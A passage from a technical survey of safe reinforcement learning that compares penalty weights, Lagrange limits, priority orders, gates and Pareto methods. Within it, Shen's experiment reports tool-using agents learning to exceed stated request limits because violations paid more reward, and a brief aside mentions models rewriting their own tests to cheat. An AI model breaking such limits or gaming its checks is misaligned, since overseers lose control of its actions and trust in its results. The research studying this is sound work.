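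Plotting reward against cost for all 25 weights shows why no single weight suits every task. The slope of this curve is the extra reward per unit of harm, as in the disk example. In a task where the robot moves in circles, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. For a hopping robot, it is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Cautious, Middling and Bold also have a shallower slope followed by a steeper one, and no fixed weight selects Middling. The middle of the hopping robot's curve may therefore average runs that ended on either side of it. Noise and smoothing could also produce the bend.

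Despite these differences, most results from all three methods lay close to the same curve. The multiplier mainly helped training end near the chosen limit. It also took ten runs for each limit, compared with 250 for each task's search, although the results of one search can be used for many limits.

### Agents that stay safer by doing less

A stricter limit can remove most of the task reward. In SafetyPointGoal1, one of the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. With Spoor and colleagues' ordinary multiplier, the robot earned a reward of 22.8 under a limit of 25, but only 6.6 under a limit of 10.

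*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses the same task for a harder problem, in which the agents never see the costs and have to infer what is safe from 40 demonstrations by a person at a keyboard. The table shows results for three of the algorithms trained on SafetyPointGoal1 and for the person.

| | Reward | Cost |
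|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SAC) | 27.5 | 49.2 |
| Inferred constraints (VICRL) | 21.9 | 63.0 |
| Their method (SafeQIL) | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 | 0 |

SafeQIL lowered the cost by 30% but lost about four fifths of the reward. VICRL, which infers constraints and then trains under them, ended with a higher cost than ordinary training did. In a task where a car-like robot must press buttons, VICRL cut the cost from 299 to 35, but its reward fell from 19.5 to −14.1. SafeQIL's reward in that task was also negative, at −3.8.

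The person earned more than twice SafeQIL's reward on SafetyPointGoal1 without incurring any cost, so the task did not require giving up so much reward. The person also did better than the agent trained with the ordinary multiplier under a limit of 10, even though that agent was trained on the true cost. A curve drawn from trained agents therefore shows what an algorithm can find, and much better policies may exist.

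Inference sometimes worked. When a robot had to circle within a boundary, VICRL cut the cost from 392 to 5.5 and earned slightly more reward than the person. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran each method with only three random seeds. They also gave none of their agents a stated limit, so their results are better evidence about unknown costs than about multipliers.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provoked unsafe behaviour so that the training would include it, then trained one of these models using constrained optimisation. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the main result as 83.58% less safety cost and 3.85% better task performance. Safety and task performance therefore do not always conflict, at least when the starting policy is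 poor at both. These figures alone do not show how a well-chosen fixed penalty would have compared.

Task success is a poor guide to safety for such robots. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked policies in simulation for faults such as pressing too hard or disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes.

A newer method improves on SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that a multiplier on average cost tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Their method pursues the task only where the robot can still stay safe and switches to recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, it had 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a task success rate 0.13 higher. *VLSA* (2025) objects that retraining a large robot model is expensive and still gives no hard guarantee.

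### Does training on the task alone make a model less safe?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that training on a task reward often leaves safety unchanged when a program can check the answers, which would reduce the need for either a weight or a limit. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful requests. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Models trained instead to copy worked solutions gave harmful answers 25 percentage points more often.

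The models differ in ways the average does not show. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
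| 7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 32B-Instruct | Copying solutions (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B-Instruct | Copying solutions (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Only the model that was initially most harmful became safer. The other four reinforcement-learning runs ended with more harmful answers, although only the 32-billion-parameter model's increase is well beyond sampling error. That model's results changed little on the other four sets. Overall, reinforcement learning reduced safety much less than copying solutions did.

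Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that the best policy under a KL penalty leaves the share of safe answers to a prompt unchanged if safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often. This policy follows the exp(score/β) rule, with the chance of success as the score. No answer to a harmful request outside the task earns any task reward, so the best policy answers such requests exactly as before. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its other answers in ways the proof does not cover.

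When success and safety are related, the paper's bound on the change in safety can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time before training and every time afterwards. The bound is then √(1/0.2 − 1) = 2, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

Safety training can also reduce task performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes this "safety tax" as particularly severe in models that depend on long chains of reasoning.

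### When breaking a rule pays

Agents that use tools often have more to gain from breaking a rule than models solving mathematics problems, which rarely reward harm. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, GRPO made tool-using agents much more harmful. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks to study this conflict between reward and rules. In one, an agent completes computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the tools do not enforce it, and extra requests earn more reward because they get more real work done. For each task, Shen verified that an agent could do the job within the rules and that some violation would earn more than any permitted strategy.

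Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO twice, each time from the original model. The first run used only the task reward, and the second also subtracted 1 from the reward for any episode that included a violation. Each figure in the table comes from 48 attempts, and useful work is scored from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
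| Useful work under the limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Useful work with wider permission | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With wider permission, the penalised agent did more work than the original, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service. In theory, the penalty is large enough if it exceeds the most that any violation could earn beyond the best permitted strategy. None of the remaining violations demonstrably earned more than that strategy, so most were probably mistakes.

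Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, 97.9% of test attempts on the computing task contained a rewarded violation after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules only partly solved the problem. The agent trained with the penalty from the start also did better on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules changed midway. It finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone.

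These results do not contradict those of Cho and colleagues, whose models received no reward for answering harmful requests, while Shen designed every conflict so that breaking the rule increased the reward. Real training data probably falls between these cases, and a developer may not know how often it rewards violations. Shen tested one small model and did not compare the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier.

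### When a limit is worth the trouble

Compared with fixed weights, constraints have done best when there were several requirements. In Roy and colleagues' game arena, training on stated limits succeeded where a search over fixed penalties had failed. In Constrained GRPO's driving tests, multipliers that changed during training kept the car on the road more often than fixed weights did. Neither comparison was quite even, because the arena's constrained agents trained for longer and the driving tests included only one set of fixed weights.

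When there is a single limit on something a program can count, a carefully tuned weight can work almost as well as a multiplier. Finding that weight takes trial runs, and the developer has to search again when the task reward or the agent's skill changes. If those are unlikely to change and the developer has already found a good weight, a multiplier adds little except another learning rate to tune.

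Constrained methods can do worse than a penalty when the limit is zero or the multiplier is badly tuned. ROSARL's penalty led to fewer collisions than a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero. A badly tuned multiplier can let an agent exceed its limit or make a language model collapse. Given Shen's results, a plain penalty is the sensible first thing to try for a rule that an agent should never break and that a program can check.

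## When do priority orders, gates and Pareto methods do better?

To set a fixed weight, a developer must decide how much task reward offsets a given amount of harm, and to use a multiplier, they must set a limit on harm. A developer may have neither figure, or may want to rule out some trade-offs entirely. Several methods use the same scores without adding them at a fixed rate, and some never combine them.

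### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the disk company forbids random mixing, Cautious, Middling and Bold are all on the front, because each step up in task reward also adds harm.

Maximising a weighted sum can't select every point on the front. On a chart with harm on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical one, policies with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line whose slope is the weight. Maximising the sum means moving that line up as far as it can go while still touching a policy. The line can then touch the front where it bulges outwards (the convex part), but not at the bottom of a dent. Middling lies in a dent, so no weight selects it.

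Randomly mixing Cautious and Bold fills in the dent. The front becomes the straight line between them, and the half-and-half mixture dominates Middling. Even without mixing, a limit on harm can select a point in a dent, because the selected point is the one with the highest task reward to the left of the vertical line that marks the limit.

### Putting safety first

A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, to maximise the next. If safety comes first, the disk company gets Cautious without choosing a weight or a limit.

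However, a strict order can give up a lot of task reward for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose the company finds a new policy, Diligent, that earns 9 and deletes a needed file once in a million episodes. The strict order still selects Cautious, which earns 4, and would even if Diligent earned nine million. Two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the task reward would almost never affect the choice. Estimation errors make this worse, because the risk estimates for two equally safe actions will differ slightly, and the strict order will choose between them based on that difference.

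Skalse and colleagues therefore add a tolerance τ. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose estimated safety is within τ of the best and chooses among them by task reward. This lowers total safety by at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 0.1, which equals the disk company's whole limit. A small enough tolerance gives exactly the strict order, but to choose it the developer would have to know how far apart the actions' true values are.

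To train neural networks with a priority order, Skalse and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm finds how safe the policy can become, then maximises task reward while keeping safety within τ of that level. This is a constrained problem, but the limit is found during training. It suits a developer who wants the safest possible agent but doesn't know how safe that is. If the lowest achievable harm is 0.08, a fixed limit of 0.05 can't be met and its multiplier rises forever, while a priority order settles at about 0.08.

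Another way to soften the order is to use a threshold, as in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Safety comes first only until it reaches the threshold, and further safety improvements don't count. With a threshold of 0.10 on harm, Diligent beats Cautious. If the agent can meet the threshold, the result is the same as under a limit. Otherwise, the agent gets as close as it can.

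Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic algorithms with RCPO and two other constrained methods on three simulated tasks. In a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent a tenth of the time, one lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents were about as safe as RCPO and earned more. In another task, a car had to cross a busy junction, and every method crashed about as often as a car driving at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. A developer who put safety first might disagree, since an agent that couldn't reduce its crashes moved on to the next objective. The lexicographic algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

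### Ranked values for an agent that accepts correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a priority order to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, from highest to lowest priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task.

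Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with weights α₁ to α₅ that fall from the first objective to the last. They must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where B is the largest possible task utility, positive or negative. For the argument to work, c has to be the smallest penalty that any irreversible effect incurs. The first condition compares what the agent loses and gains by not waiting. Its score for waiting falls from +1 to −1, a loss of 2α₁. It can gain at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on irreversible effects and 2Bα₅ on the task. Halving everything gives the condition. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough.

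This is another case of a large enough penalty, and it works only if task utility is bounded and there is a smallest possible violation. If some effect has a penalty of only 0.01, it lowers the agent's total by 0.21, while the task can add up to 2. The agent maximizing the sum then accepts that effect in exchange for task utility, which a true priority order would never allow. Even when the ranking holds, the best policy waits for approval in every situation, however trivial the action.

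Nayebi also bounds the probability that an agent with learned objectives acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible effect:

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The margins Δ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error in total utility over all possible histories. If the learned truthfulness score rates a single lie as true, the model error is 2α₃. Δ₂ is always smaller than 2α₃, so the bound is then above 4 and rules out nothing.

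A second theorem covers tasks with many steps, but it requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by B). The margin Δ₃ is smaller than α₄, which is less than a quarter of that sum, so the condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because both sides of the condition grow together. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts only about 1% as much as an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan over long tasks.

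### Making one reward depend on another

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. With separate scores, a developer can build a gate, a rule that uses one score to determine whether the other counts.

A simple gate sets the reward to the safety score if that score is below a threshold, and to the helpfulness score otherwise. The scores must be scaled so that any answer above the threshold receives a higher reward than any answer below it. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.2. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0.15 receives 0.15, while a safe but unhelpful refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 receives only 0.1. Adding 1 to the reward of every answer above the threshold would fix this.

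Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a gate of a different form:

reward k counts if reward l ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

In the paper's mathematics experiment, the gate allowed the reward for short answers only when the answer was correct. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with the paper's own normalisation and from 50.2% to 53.3% with standard GRPO. But the share of answers that broke the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with the paper's normalisation and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased these violations, so the weight had become a usable way to control them.

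Performance suffered only on the requirement whose reward was gated. A developer should therefore make the task reward depend on safety. Making the safety reward depend on task success would remove the penalty for harm from every attempt that fails at the task.

A gate does not limit how often a policy causes harm by chance. Suppose the disk company gives the task reward only when the agent deletes no needed file, and for each policy, harm is equally likely whatever the agent earns in an episode. Bold then averages 10 × 0.8 = 8, Middling 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and Cautious 4, so training selects Bold. The gate takes away Bold's reward of 10 in a harmful episode, which is equivalent to a penalty of 10, far below the 30 needed to make Cautious the best policy. A gate works better when the content of an answer determines whether it is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

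### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores, instead of averaging them, makes it hard for a high score to offset a very low one. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety has the same average, 0.5, as an answer that scores 0.5 on both, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

OpenAI used a product when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

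helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a borderline one. The method replaced training that taught models to judge the request and either comply or refuse. An earlier model, o3, had fully answered one question about igniting a firework material and refused another that asked for the same facts in more suspicious words. The new reward scores the answer itself.

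Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives zero for both a helpful but dangerous answer (1 × 0) and a safe but unhelpful bare refusal (0 × 1), so the reward doesn't favor the refusal. OpenAI's helpfulness score avoids this by also counting indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but their formula multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores without setting a safety limit. A borderline answer with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 1 gets a reward of 0.7, more than a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6. When safety is always 0 or 1, the product is a gate and has the same problem with harm that happens by chance.

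Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with refusal training. Human reviewers who compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. On a wider set of about 9,000 prompts, an automatic grader rated the new model safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

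This is good evidence for scoring answers instead of requests. It is weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the experiment didn't include a model trained on their sum. The number problems on which a model could cheat by rewriting its own test provide more direct evidence, because multiplying worked much better than adding on them.

### Sums that level off

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each preference score before adding it:

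log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are an answer's scores for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, and each ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r − ref) is the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats both references, if the two judgements are independent once the answer is fixed.

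Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats each of two references 90% of the time with an answer that beats one reference 45% of the time and the other 99%. A plain sum of the ordinary scores treats the answers as equal, at about 4.4 each. But the first answer has an 81% chance of beating both references, and the second has a 45% chance. With a KL weight of 1, training on the transformed sum favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

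The reference answer also supplies a zero point, which comparisons alone leave undefined. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the score that only 15% of the original model's answers exceeded.

The transformation levels off only at the top, so an answer can gain at most 0.69 by improving on the reference. The penalty for being worse than the reference keeps growing. Answers 3 and 10 points worse get about −3 and −10, whereas the bounded reward discussed earlier gave them almost the same value.

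Even so, a harmful answer can still win under this sum. Suppose a refusal matches the harmlessness reference but falls 5 points below the helpfulness reference, for a total of −5.7. A harmful answer that falls 3 points below the harmlessness reference but scores 3 points above the helpfulness reference totals −3.1, so it wins. Neither answer is likely to beat both references, but the harmful one is more likely to.

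In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the plain sum did at every strength of the KL penalty. Models trained on the plain sum usually got worse on one of the two.

### Learning only from clear improvements

Pareto dominance can also guide training without weights that trade one objective against another. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on tasks with several pass-or-fail checks. It ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more.

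Suppose three programs face three tests. Program A passes the first two, B passes only the third and C passes only the first. A dominates C, but neither can be ranked against B. The training objective raises the total probability of every full ranking that puts A above C, wherever B falls. In this case, that probability is

exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_C))

where s is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the current model is than the reference model to write the program. B drops out entirely.

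In a small programming exercise with 60 checks, this method reached a 90% chance of writing a perfect program after about 100,000 attempts, in all five runs of each of three versions. Rewarding only perfect programs never reached that level in 512,000 attempts, and rewarding the share of checks passed reached it in seven of the 15 runs. In one version, models trained on the share of checks passed 98% of them on average after 153,600 attempts, but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. If that check had been the safety rule, the models would have broken it almost every time despite their high average.

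The gains on ordinary tasks were smaller. On a set of short Python problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% completely, compared with 42.5% when the reward was the share of tests passed. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9% and 66.6%.

None of these experiments involved safety, and dominance has an obvious gap there. An agent that finishes the task and causes harm passes one check, and an agent that does neither passes the other. Neither dominates, so training learns nothing from the pair, although this is exactly the conflict that a safety rule is supposed to settle. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a group of answers gives no signal when none dominates another. This becomes common as checks multiply. If two answers each pass every check with probability ½, independently, the chance that one dominates the other is

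2 × (3/4)ᴷ − 2 × (1/2)ᴷ

for K checks. That is 63% for two checks, 11% for ten and 0.6% for 20.

### Choosing after training

A developer can also train a family of policies under different weights or limits, plot the results and then choose one. Researchers produced such a family in the study of simulated robots by training agents with 25 fixed weights per task. Using a series of limits instead of weights can also find policies where the trade-off curve bends inward. Yamashita and colleagues cite a related method, Vector Policy Optimization, which trains a model to produce varied answers that specialise in different trade-offs.

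Training many large models is expensive, so Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model unchanged and set the trade-off when it answers. Their method, LARA, writes several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest value of

helpfulness − λ × cost

To find λ, the method samples answers to a small set of calibration prompts and gives each answer a weight of exp((helpfulness − λ × cost)/β). It then searches for the λ at which the weighted average cost equals the limit. Raising λ never raises this average, so the search is quick. In the disk example with β = 1, the search gives λ = 30 for a limit of 0.10. If the company tightens the limit to 0.05, a new search gives about 36.5, and nobody has to retrain the agent.

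This λ only approximately solves the constrained problem when the system picks the best of several complete answers, although Chittepu and colleagues say that it does solve it. Picking the best answer doesn't follow the exponential rule used in the search. If the disk agent draws four policies and keeps the best one, harm is 0.16 at λ = 29 and 0.04 at λ = 31, whereas the exponential rule gives 0.108 and 0.092. Chittepu and colleagues call the result a heuristic for methods that steer each token as the model writes.

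In their tests, the calibrated value worked well on the learned cost. Two models with 3 billion parameters broke the limit at smaller values of λ and met it at larger ones, where their answers were less helpful. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, still gave the best balance overall. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of one of the two models' answers hardly changed as λ rose from 0 to more than three times the calibrated value. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models they used as evaluators). But λ may also have changed the learned scores more than the harm, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

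The calibration also holds only for prompts like the ones in the sample, and it limits only the average cost.

### From a front to a decision

A Pareto front shows which choices are available, but somebody still has to decide whose losses matter and how much. Everywhere on the disk company's front with mixing, each extra 0.01 of harm adds 0.3 units of task reward, so the front's shape gives no reason to prefer a harm of 0.10 to 0.05. The designers and the lawyers may want different points. If the company counts harm to each group separately, there are three objectives and far more policies that no other policy dominates.

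A front is also only as accurate as the measurements used to build it. If the cost model estimates Bold's harm as 0.08 instead of 0.20, Bold appears to dominate Middling, so Middling is left off the front and isn't offered as a choice.

Once people have agreed on a point, they can write it as a limit. The table lists a reasonable first method for common situations.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main weakness |
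|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the limit and can measure harm | A limit with a Lagrange multiplier | Protects only the average |
| The developer doesn't know what level of safety is achievable | A priority order with a tolerance | The agent may do very little of the task |
| Many stakeholders disagree about the trade-off | A family of policies, or a trade-off set at use, followed by an agreed limit | Somebody still has to choose |
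| The cost model is unreliable | Gates based on checks that a program can run, plus human review of the finished agent's work | Covers only harms that the checks or reviewers can recognise |
| A single harm would be catastrophic | A block or human approval outside the policy, plus a large penalty in training | Slows the work, and fails if the block or the reviewer misses the danger |
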